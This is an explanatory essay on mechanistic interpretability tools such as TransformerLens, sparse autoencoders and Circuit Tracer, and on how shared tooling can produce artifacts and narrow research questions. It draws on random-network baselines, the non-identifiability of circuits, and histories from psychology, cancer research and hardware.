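# How shared interpretability tools can create artifacts and narrow research questions

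## How researchers use shared tools to look inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can repeat every multiplication the model performs, but this explains little because nobody chose the individual weights or recorded what they are for. Researchers try to work out the explanation after training, ideally as an algorithm that a person could read. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) contrasts this aim with older explanation methods, which mostly measure how strongly each part of an input influences the output without examining the computation in between.

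Interpretability is a young field whose members know each other. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), for example, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. Some companies have in-house software for the work. Most other researchers rely on shared tools, meaning the libraries, pre-trained feature dictionaries, dashboards and standard recipes that many groups use without rebuilding them. Mistakes in these tools, and corrections to them, can therefore show up in many papers at once.

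### Layers that add to a running total

Almost every current language model is a transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use to try out methods, has vectors of 768 numbers and twelve layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds the update to them. The running vector at a token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

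Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions, and GPT-2 small has twelve of them per layer. Each head calculates how much weight to give each earlier position and copies information from those positions accordingly. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every update. A researcher can separate this sum into its parts and measure how much one head contributed to the logit of one word. Sawant and Krejčí compare the stream to a shared memory, in which different modules store information and retrieve it independently.

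### One sentence through GPT-2 small

The field's standard worked example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "After John and Mary went to the store ...", and the right next word is "John". To predict it, the model has to tell the name that occurs once from the name that occurs twice.

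To look inside a language model, researchers first load it in a library that exposes its activations. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one point inside it while processing a text. Neel Nanda wrote one such library, TransformerLens, in 2022 after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He was frustrated that open software offered plenty of help with training and running models but very little with studying their internals. TransformerLens puts a hook point around every activation, where researchers can attach a hook, a piece of code that reads the activation or changes it before the computation continues.

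Nanda shows both uses in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. One hook disables a single attention head in the first layer by setting part of its activations to zero. This raises the loss on a test sentence, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, from 3.999 to 5.453. So the head does something useful on that sentence, but the loss alone doesn't show what.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and looks at what happens to the output. Nanda pairs the clean IOI prompt with a corrupted one in which John gives the milk, so that the right answer becomes "Mary". The metric is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". It comes to 4.276 on the clean prompt, which means that the model rates John about 72 times as probable as Mary, and to −2.738 on the corrupted prompt. Nanda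 then reruns the corrupted prompt some two hundred times, once for every combination of layer and token position. Each time a hook replaces the residual stream at that one spot with its value from the clean run. The score for each spot is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where all the terms are logit differences. A patch that changes nothing scores 0 and a patch that fully restores the clean answer scores 1. A patched difference of 0.77 would score one half.

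The scores form a fairly clear pattern. In the early layers, only the second occurrence of a name matters, because the two prompts are otherwise identical. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) then move this information to the last position, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

Several libraries support this kind of experiment, and they differ in whose code runs the model. For years, TransformerLens used its own rewritten version of every architecture it supported. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced on 17 April that the library now wraps the original code from Hugging Face, the company whose platform hosts most openly available models. This brought the number of supported models to about 9,000. The release also made weight processing optional. This step, previously the default, rewrites a model's weights on loading to make analysis easier.

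NNsight has worked on a model's original code from the start, and it supports any model written in PyTorch, the usual programming framework for neural networks. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) pairs it with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs the same experiment on remote machines when a model does not fit on a researcher's own. Northeastern University develops the service with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The NNsight team released version 0.8.4 of the package on 23 November 2026.

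When a tool works on a model's original code, a script written for GPT-2 fails on Llama because each architecture names its parts differently. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives these parts the same names in more than 50 model variants. When it loads a model, it also runs a few tests, such as checking that attention weights sum to 1 and that an intervention changes the output. Another library, pyvene, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, lets users list interventions in a configuration instead of coding each one.

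### From activations to features

Patching locates information without showing how the model encodes it. The encoding is hard to read from single neurons (individual entries in an MLP's activation) because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space, one for each concept.

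A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a small second network that researchers train on activations from the model under study. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, and f is a much longer list with one number for each latent, that is, for each entry in the SAE's dictionary. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, so x̂, the reconstruction, is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active, plus a constant. Training adjusts both matrices and both b vectors to make the following loss as small as possible:

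‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum grows with the total activity of the latents, so minimizing the loss pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The constant λ sets how much error the researcher will accept in exchange for fewer active latents. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways, for example by keeping only the k most active latents, but they still trade accuracy for sparsity. The loss doesn't reward directions for matching human concepts or for being used by the model's later layers. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce directions with both properties, but they disagree about how often it does.

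One SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, takes in the 2,304 numbers of the residual stream at layer 12 and has about 16,000 latents. A researcher can load it with one command in SAELens, a library by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. The SAE works on any activation of the right length, whichever library extracted it. Researchers can also train new SAEs with SAELens or with dictionary_learning, a library by Samuel Marks and colleagues that collects activations through NNsight.

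Training a good SAE takes a lot of text and computing, and each layer of each model needs its own. Many researchers therefore start with SAEs that others have trained. The SAE for layer 12 comes from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind made for its Gemma 2 models. A successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3.

A latent is initially identified only by a number, so researchers use automated interpretation to label it. A language model receives passages on which the latent is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common. To score the description, a language model predicts from it alone where the latent will be active in other text, and the researcher compares the predictions with the actual activity. A latent that is active on the second "Mary" of the IOI prompt might be labeled "repeated names" or "female first names", depending on which passages the language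 model received.

Most people meet these labels on Neuronpedia, a website created by Johnny Lin and operated by Decode Research, a research organisation. Its page for a latent shows the description, the most strongly activating passages and the output words the latent promotes. Users can search 50 million latents and other vectors by the wording of their descriptions. They can also change a latent's value and see how the model's text changes. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes a division of labour in which researchers do the research and the site does everything else, from visualisation to hosting. The platform is open source and now runs models on its own software, interp-engine. The description a visitor reads is two steps removed from the activation, because an SAE first rewrote the activation as latents and a language model then put a latent into words.

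### From features to circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour. For IOI, the Redwood researchers proposed a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that a name has already occurred, others pass this on to the last position and steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The Redwood researchers worked this out largely by hand, through many rounds of patching. Later researchers wrote programs to search for such circuits.

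Circuit Tracer, a library from 2025, builds circuits out of features. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as fellows at Anthropic, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, and Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia. The library depends on transcoders, which are related to SAEs. An SAE is trained to reconstruct an activation from a small number of active latents. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, also using a small number of active latents. It can therefore replace the MLP, so researchers can trace influence through the layer from latent to latent.

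Given a prompt, circuit-tracer computes the direct effect of every active latent and every input token on each later latent and on the most likely output words. It does the same for the error, the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. The resulting attribution graph is usually far too large to read, so the program prunes it. By default it keeps the nodes that together carry 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and the connections that carry 98 per cent. To test the graph, the researcher changes a latent's value and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

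The tools depend heavily on one another. Someone who runs Circuit Tracer on Gemma 2 2B with the default options uses TransformerLens to run the model, transcoders from Gemma Scope to replace its MLPs, and very possibly Neuronpedia's labels to read the graph. Some of these parts have alternatives. According to Neuronpedia, Circuit Tracer has been able to run on NNsight instead of TransformerLens since January 2026, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen note that several groups have re-implemented the underlying method. Still, a researcher who changes the library but keeps the transcoders has replaced only part of the setup.

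### Artifacts and narrowing

An artifact is a product of the tool or the analysis that a researcher mistakes for a fact about the model. Artifacts can arise in the workflow above for quite different reasons.

Sometimes the software does not do what its user thinks. A hook in TransformerLens stays attached until something removes it, so a script that crashes halfway can leave a head silenced in every later experiment of the session. Dumas reports a more serious case. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned the activation itself instead of a tuple with the activation as its first item. Code that still took the first item could then get the first text in a batch instead. This caused bugs in many interpretability experiments without producing an error message. The TransformerLens notebook also has a harmless slip. Nanda's text describes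 silencing head 7, but the code silences head 8, and the printed losses don't reveal the mismatch.

Correct software can also produce an artifact if the method finds structure in any input. A clustering program told to find five groups will find five even in random dots. Similarly, SAE training produces a dictionary regardless of where the activations came from, and a language model asked to describe a latent will nearly always write something plausible. Because the output looks like a discovery in every case, it is evidence only if the same procedure gives a visibly worse result when there is nothing to discover. Researchers have to run that comparison separately.

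Results also depend on the settings the analyst chooses. In the IOI experiment, the clean and corrupted prompts differ in a single word. A component that does the same thing on both, such as one that detects that a person's name is due next, scores zero even if the model would do badly without it. If Nanda had instead replaced both names with unrelated words, such a component might have scored high. Similarly, raising Circuit Tracer's threshold above 80 per cent yields a larger circuit for the same prompt. Neither choice is an error, but an artifact arises when a researcher reports "the circuit for this task" and another defensible choice would have produced a different one.

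These problems need different checks. Comparing a library's output with the original model's can expose a bug, but it will not show that a method finds patterns in noise. Repeating the analysis under other settings will not expose a bug that affects every run.

Shared tools can also narrow research questions without making any result false. Suppose that most groups studied short prompts on Gemma 2 2B because its transcoders are free to download and the model runs on modest hardware. Every circuit they published could be correct, but behaviour that appears only over a long conversation, or in models that have no transcoders, would go unstudied. Replication would not reveal the gap, since each replication would start from the same questions. Better tools might even make this worse, because users of a more reliable library have less reason to work on anything it does not support.

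## The view that standard tools produce false findings

Standard analyses of language models often produce sensible explanations, such as a group of neurons that tracks sentiment or a circuit for a rule of grammar. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that these explanations are weak evidence, because the same kinds of analysis also produce sensible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation's plausibility therefore can't show that it describes anything the model learned. The title alludes to a 2009 brain-scan study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon.

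The paper, which the group revised in November 2026, collects such cases for most of the field's methods, including SAEs and patching.

### Sentiment in an untrained network

In a demonstration, Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They still found the reviewers' sentiment in the activations using a standard analysis.

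Part of such a result can be due to chance. BERT has twelve layers with 768 numbers each, or 9,216 in total. If a researcher tests each for a correlation with sentiment at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 460 will pass even if none is related to sentiment. A multiple-comparison correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows, removes these chance hits.

A probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, can succeed even when the model is untrained. An untrained BERT still gives each word its own vector, so a sentence with "dreadful" in it produces different activations from one with "delightful", and a probe can learn the difference from labelled examples. The activations do contain the information, but it is a mistake to conclude that the model worked it out.

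Méloux and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with 100 randomly initialised copies of it instead of with guessing. The p-value is (1 + the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / 101. On sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. They caution that the other layers still contain this information, much of which is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

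The results were more favourable to the trained model in a third test, in which probes on Pythia-160m, a small open model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation, and random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So a finding can hold up in a comparison with random networks but turn out much smaller.

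### Earlier warnings

Researchers in other parts of AI had met the problem before. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised a trained image classifier's weights layer by layer, starting from the output. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced essentially the same maps throughout. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. Integrated gradients was harder to judge by eye. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several rounds of randomisation, although the signs of the values no longer had any relation to the original ones.

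*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the test's results depend on the images used. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore be usable on another.

Probes went through a similar episode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech finds grammar in a model's activations or simply learns the task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred. No model has any reason to encode these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task is its selectivity:

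| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about the model. The control also changed a comparison between layers of ELMo, the language model in the study. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

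Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents the method as a baseline for probes.

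### Four ways an explanation can fail

*Dead Salmons* distinguishes four failures, which is useful because they have different remedies.

Estimation error comes from limited data. Researchers find a circuit using a sample of prompts, and a different sample might have given a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites the example of EAP-IG, a common automated method for finding circuits, which produces markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Larger samples reduce this kind of error.

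A method is misspecified when it cannot express any good explanation. Probes and SAEs often assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. If the model encodes a concept differently, the method still returns the best direction it can find. The warning sign is an error that stays high no matter how much data the researcher adds.

The third failure, non-identifiability, occurs when several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider it the underlying problem.

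Finally, the measurement may not match the claim. Setting neurons to zero tests whether a model depends on them, but researchers could mistake the result for evidence of what the neurons represent. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered questions about capital cities with two options each. Zeroing twelve selected neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the answers barely changed, because these neurons have nearly the same values on every question. The model needs that constant signal, but there is no evidence that it contains information about any particular capital.

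*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding error with probes. A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but the model may never use that information.

### When several explanations fit

In the formal version in *Dead Salmons*, a researcher who wants to explain a model chooses three things: a set of questions about the model, with a weight μ on each; a class of admissible explanations; and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The total error of an explanation e is

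L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[ D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q) ]

or in words, its average error over the questions. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest L, apart from differences that the researcher has decided to ignore. If two explanations tie, more data won't separate them, since L is already the average over all the questions and not over a sample.

In the paper's minimal example, a network has one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, which both copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X. A candidate circuit keeps some nodes and fixes the others at 0.

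| Nodes kept | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the researcher asks only whether a circuit reproduces the network's normal output, the first three rows tie. "A does it" and "B does it" are then perfect but incompatible explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small and swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Forcing the nodes to particular values breaks the tie, because only the circuit with both nodes then matches the network everywhere.

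This is a case of overdetermination, where the network contains more than one path sufficient for the behaviour. Underspecification occurs when the class of explanations is so flexible that several fit the evidence equally well, even if the network has no redundant parts. For example, the activation (3, 1) is 3 times the direction (1, 0) plus 1 times (0, 1), but it is also 2 times (1, 1) plus 1 times (1, −1). Both descriptions are exact and both use two directions. The same ambiguity arises when an SAE is fitted to millions of activations. Favouring sparse descriptions narrows the options but does not guarantee that only one remains.

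Researchers can address overdetermination by asking more kinds of questions, as in the last two columns of the table, though in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the redundant paths. They can address underspecification by allowing fewer explanations.

Many of the same researchers had already counted the alternatives in networks small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each allowed about 536 consistent ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons.

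Some of these disagreements are shallow. For another network of the same size, the paper lists all the formulas that passed a causal test. Two of them use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron signals "or" or its negation. Other disagreements are real, because either of two neurons in that network can serve as the "or" step. The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. The number fell as the network had to learn more gates at once, up to four. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so the toy results don't predict how many explanations a language model would have.

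Evidence from real models is less exhaustive but supports the same conclusion. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Copying the values of twelve neurons from the first-step question often made a model prefer the intermediate name, Simba, to the right answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. The full group switched the preference in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of those cases, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that each switched the preference alone.

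### Is the question at fault?

Many researchers would accept these results without blaming the tools. If a network has two paths that can each perform a task, there is no single circuit for that task to find, even with a better version of TransformerLens or circuit-tracer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a comparison of models with about a billion parameters, calls the question "what is the circuit for capability X" malformed. It is like asking for the protein for vision, when vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods use different ones. But this analogy concerns differences between models, which could exist even if each model had only one circuit for the task, whereas each XOR network had many explanations.

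In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer better support for the reply. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one simple task, continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The circuits had different connections depending on whether the prompts used common or rare tokens. But circuits from one group of prompts worked about as well on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. This suggests that the models do not process rare words separately. The tests were capable of detecting a difference, because they found one in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules. On this account, researchers can get a stable answer about the computation even though the connections they find vary with the prompts.

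*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also starts from non-uniqueness, but its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers have to measure in each case whether the alternatives are equivalent.

A more relaxed reply is that explanations do not need to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different basic quantities and make the same predictions. An explanation that lets an engineer predict or control a model may be good enough even if there are competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues have some sympathy for this view in *Dead Salmons*, but they note that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if nobody runs it on a suitable null. They also concede the reply's central point, since identifiability, as they define it, depends on the question as well as the network.

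Researchers often use a tool to get a correct answer to a narrow question, such as which connections preserve the output when the rest are set to zero, and then report it as the answer to a broader one. "The tool produced a false finding" is therefore often the wrong description. Better software can reduce estimation error and allow richer kinds of explanation, but it cannot give a single answer to a question that has several.

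The tool contributes to the problem, however. Its default settings commit users to the narrow question, and they may not realise that there was a choice. If the program prints only one circuit, users can't tell from the output that others tied with it. Sharing the tool makes this harder to notice, because if fifty groups use the same defaults, the program may select the same circuit from the tied set every time, and their agreement will look like replication.

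## The view that standard tools decide which questions are asked

If fifty groups use the same tools, they will probably ask similar questions too, even if every answer they publish is correct.

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan gave this view its best-known form in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), where he wrote that a small boy with a hammer "will find that everything he encounters needs pounding". Kaplan called this the law of the instrument and thought it applied to scientists, who tend to formulate problems so that solving them requires the techniques they are good at. For example, when asked to select trainee pilots, one psychologist will hold long interviews, another will use projective tests and a third will run statistics on questionnaires. Between them, these psychologists cover a good part of the problem because their methods differ, but a field that shares one tool loses this variety.

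### When a tool becomes a theory

In *From Tools to Theories*, Gigerenzer (1991) traced how the statistical methods that psychologists used to analyze their data turned into theories of the mind.

For more than a century, psychologists had held that a person hears a faint tone if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a threshold. In the 1950s, Tanner and Swets proposed that the mind works more like a statistician. It compares how likely the sensation would be with and without a tone, then applies a cut-off that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had developed this procedure for choosing between two hypotheses, and psychologists had only recently begun to use such methods routinely. The theory led to new questions, such as how to shift a listener's cut-off, and to new data, because experimenters began to record false alarms as well as misses.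 Tanner and Swets admitted that the theory seemed inconsistent with much of the existing data, so that data can't have inspired it.

In 1967, Harold Kelley proposed that people identify causes by unconsciously performing an analysis of variance, a technique that about 70 per cent of experimental articles in psychology already used. The technique requires repeated observations, so experimenters began telling their subjects how often events occurred. Earlier, Albert Michotte had shown people moving dots that seemed to push or chase each other, and Jean Piaget had distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking. Research in Kelley's style concentrated on the one kind of cause that analysis of variance can detect.

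To show that the tool mattered, Gigerenzer looked at what happened before psychologists adopted it. L. L. Thurstone published a model in 1927 that was mathematically equivalent to the later theory of detection, but neither he nor his followers interpreted it as a mind making statistical decisions. In the 1940s, Egon Brunswik described perception as the work of an intuitive statistician, but his statistician used correlation, the favourite technique of a rival school, and experimental psychologists mostly rejected the idea. These are only two cases, and Brunswik took years to state the comparison clearly, which probably contributed to its rejection.

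Interpretability researchers first proposed superposition and then turned to SAEs to undo it. This order fits Thomas Kuhn's account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. As *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language technology, points out, Kuhn's account allows for a field's reigning view to shape the tools its members build. The tools can then entrench that view. Once researchers can download a dictionary of directions, they can easily start using "feature" to mean "latent", and the question of how many features a model has becomes a question about the size of the dictionary.

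### How a field narrows

The history of psychology and studies of cancer research and computing suggest how standard tools come to decide which questions are asked. A tool makes some experiments easier to run, and newcomers train on them. Researchers begin to compare results in the tool's terms, and reviewers ask for such results. Researchers then stop pursuing hypotheses that don't fit those terms.

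Cancer research shows the effect of cost most clearly. For *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura interviewed researchers and observed laboratories in the United States. Molecular biologists and tumour virologists there had put together what she calls a standardised package. It combined the theory that certain normal genes can turn into cancer genes (oncogenes) with techniques for cutting and recombining DNA. Fujimura returned to the concept of a standardised package in a chapter of Pickering's collection *Science as Practice and Culture* (1992). Separating DNA fragments with a centrifuge had once taken exceptional skill, or "golden hands". By the early 1980s, a laboratory could buy standard equipment, order enzymes by post and follow the recipes in a manual. It could also get samples of the suspected genes for little more than the cost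 of shipping. Researchers in other specialities could therefore take up oncogene research without reorganising their laboratories. The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 with $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since the category was new in 1983 and researchers had good reasons to describe their work as oncogene research.

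Interpretability methods also differ in how much work they require. With a ready-made SAE, a researcher can list the active latents within minutes, but someone who suspects that a different kind of decomposition would be better has to collect activations, then train and debug a new network, before seeing any results.

Projects that are easy to fund and produce data quickly matter most to people at the start of a career. One graduate student told Fujimura that a professor had recommended oncogenes: "There's the funding, go for it." A senior investigator explained that young scientists need data quickly to support their first grant application, so they add a small piece to a popular topic and avoid the fundamental problems. In interpretability, the obvious first exercise is activation patching on the IOI task, which the TransformerLens notebook explains line by line. Anyone who has completed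 it can find the heads that matter for a task, perhaps without ever asking whether heads are the right units. Newcomers also tend to learn only the field's recent history. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that popular tutorials and guides often begin their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022, although researchers had published analyses of neural language models since at least 2016.

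Researchers then compare methods by the tool's own measures. For example, they can easily rank two SAEs by reconstruction error at the same number of active latents, but they can't rank a method that produces no latents this way, however much it explains. Automated interpretation has a similar limitation, because its score suits things that are either on or off at a given word.

In psychology, journals completed the process. By the early 1950s, half of the psychology departments at leading American universities taught the new statistics and required them of graduate students. By 1955, more than 80 per cent of experimental articles in leading journals used them, and editors later required submissions to include significance tests. This part of the account fits interpretability less well. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs, forums and chat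 servers or at invitation-only workshops, so journal and conference reviewers can't have done much to form the field's habits. Reviewers could still reinforce those habits. A reviewer can reasonably ask how a new method compares with an SAE, and if enough reviewers did so, nearly every paper would contain SAE results, though this is conjecture.

Researchers can abandon a hypothesis because they test it with unsuitable equipment and it seems to fail. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Most of the algorithms behind deep neural networks existed decades before the networks were successful. The languages that AI researchers learned, LISP and Prolog, were designed for logical expressions and were awkward for neural networks. Training the networks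 also required multiplying large matrices, which ordinary processors did too slowly. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games and animation, happened to be fast enough. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

During the decades in between, a failed experiment with neural networks looked like evidence against them. A new way of decomposing activations could look just as unpromising today if its inventor tested it with improvised code and compared it with SAEs that many people had spent years improving. Hooker's more recent example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the chips most researchers now use. Nobody knows whether capsule networks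 would have succeeded on other hardware. Hooker concedes that such questions are hard to answer, which is a weakness of the whole view, because anyone can claim that a neglected idea would have done well with better tools.

### Directions, heads and layers

It is easier to show how a tool's vocabulary limits hypotheses, because this can be worked out on paper. An SAE has one direction per latent. Suppose that a model instead represents the day of the week as a point on a circle,

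(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

with k running from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The model could then add three days by rotating the point by three sevenths of a turn.

An SAE can reconstruct these points perfectly with seven latents, one per day, with only one active at a time. If every direction has length one, the penalty on latent activity, Σ|fᵢ|, is 1 for each day. The SAE could reconstruct the points equally well with four latents along the two axes of the plane (two per axis, since a latent can't be negative), but the penalty would average about 1.27. Training therefore favours one latent per day.

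A researcher who inspects the latents will find "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, and every label will be correct. An attribution graph for "three days after Monday" might show a link from the Monday latent to the Thursday latent, which looks like an entry in a lookup table. The directions for the days still form a circle, with neighbouring days about 51 degrees apart. But the researcher has to think of measuring the angles, and a list of labelled latents gives no reason to do so. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue more generally that SAEs still assume linearity and sparsity. They also cite work in which recurrent networks, an older architecture, stored sequences in a non-linear form.

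Hook libraries have a similar effect on explanations of circuits. Their hook points are named after the model's parts, such as layers and attention heads, so the natural experiment is to patch these parts one at a time. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 144 runs, while testing every pair would take 10,296 and every group of three 487,344. Researchers therefore usually begin with single heads, and the explanation becomes a list of heads and their roles. If thirty heads each contributed slightly to a function, their individual scores might all be close to zero.

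The software doesn't rule out other experiments. A hook can change a direction that runs across several heads, but the researcher has to specify the direction and so must already have a hypothesis. Heads and layers are real parts of a transformer that any library would probably name, so it would be unfair to blame TransformerLens for that vocabulary. An SAE's latents, by contrast, don't correspond to anything the model's designers put in the network.

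### Critics inside the field

Some of the harshest criticism comes from AI safety researchers. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accuses most of them of streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth explains this mainly by selection. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice picks a hard one, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves for other work. Bob picks an easy one, gets results and receives more funding. Across the field, this favours easy problems whether or not they matter. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hard part of her problem, sees no way to start and switches to something easier, which she then finds a way to justify.

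Wentworth assumes the accusation is true, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and allows that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. The post is about alignment research in general, and its remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. The selection argument still applies to tools, because a library that produces a clear plot in an afternoon makes it much easier to do what Bob does.

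Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". In its strict technical sense, it describes research that identifies the causal steps from a model's input to its output. In a looser sense, it describes any study of a model's internals. It can also refer to the work of a particular community, which grew up around AI safety and Anthropic's publications, or to all interpretability research. They argue that this community entered language research without engaging with the researchers already working in it, and then reinvented some of their methods and repeated their debates.

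This history allows a rough test of whether tools determine research questions, since two groups with partly separate traditions studied the same kind of model. The results are mixed. The older group is more interested in linguistics and in automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, while these topics remain a niche in mechanistic work, as one would expect if training and tools shape questions. But the two groups also arrived independently at many of the same methods, which suggests that the models themselves influence how researchers study them. The comparison can't isolate the effect of tools, because the groups also differed in their motives, funding and where they published.

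Prestige is a rival explanation for some of the narrowing. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the community, and its promising SAE results in 2023 set off a flurry of follow-up papers. Gemma Scope was part of that flurry. So at least at first, researchers chose SAEs because they were excited about them, not because good ones were free to download, and this excitement led some of them to make good ones available. The free SAEs may since have kept people working on the method for longer than excitement alone would have.

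### Working where the light is

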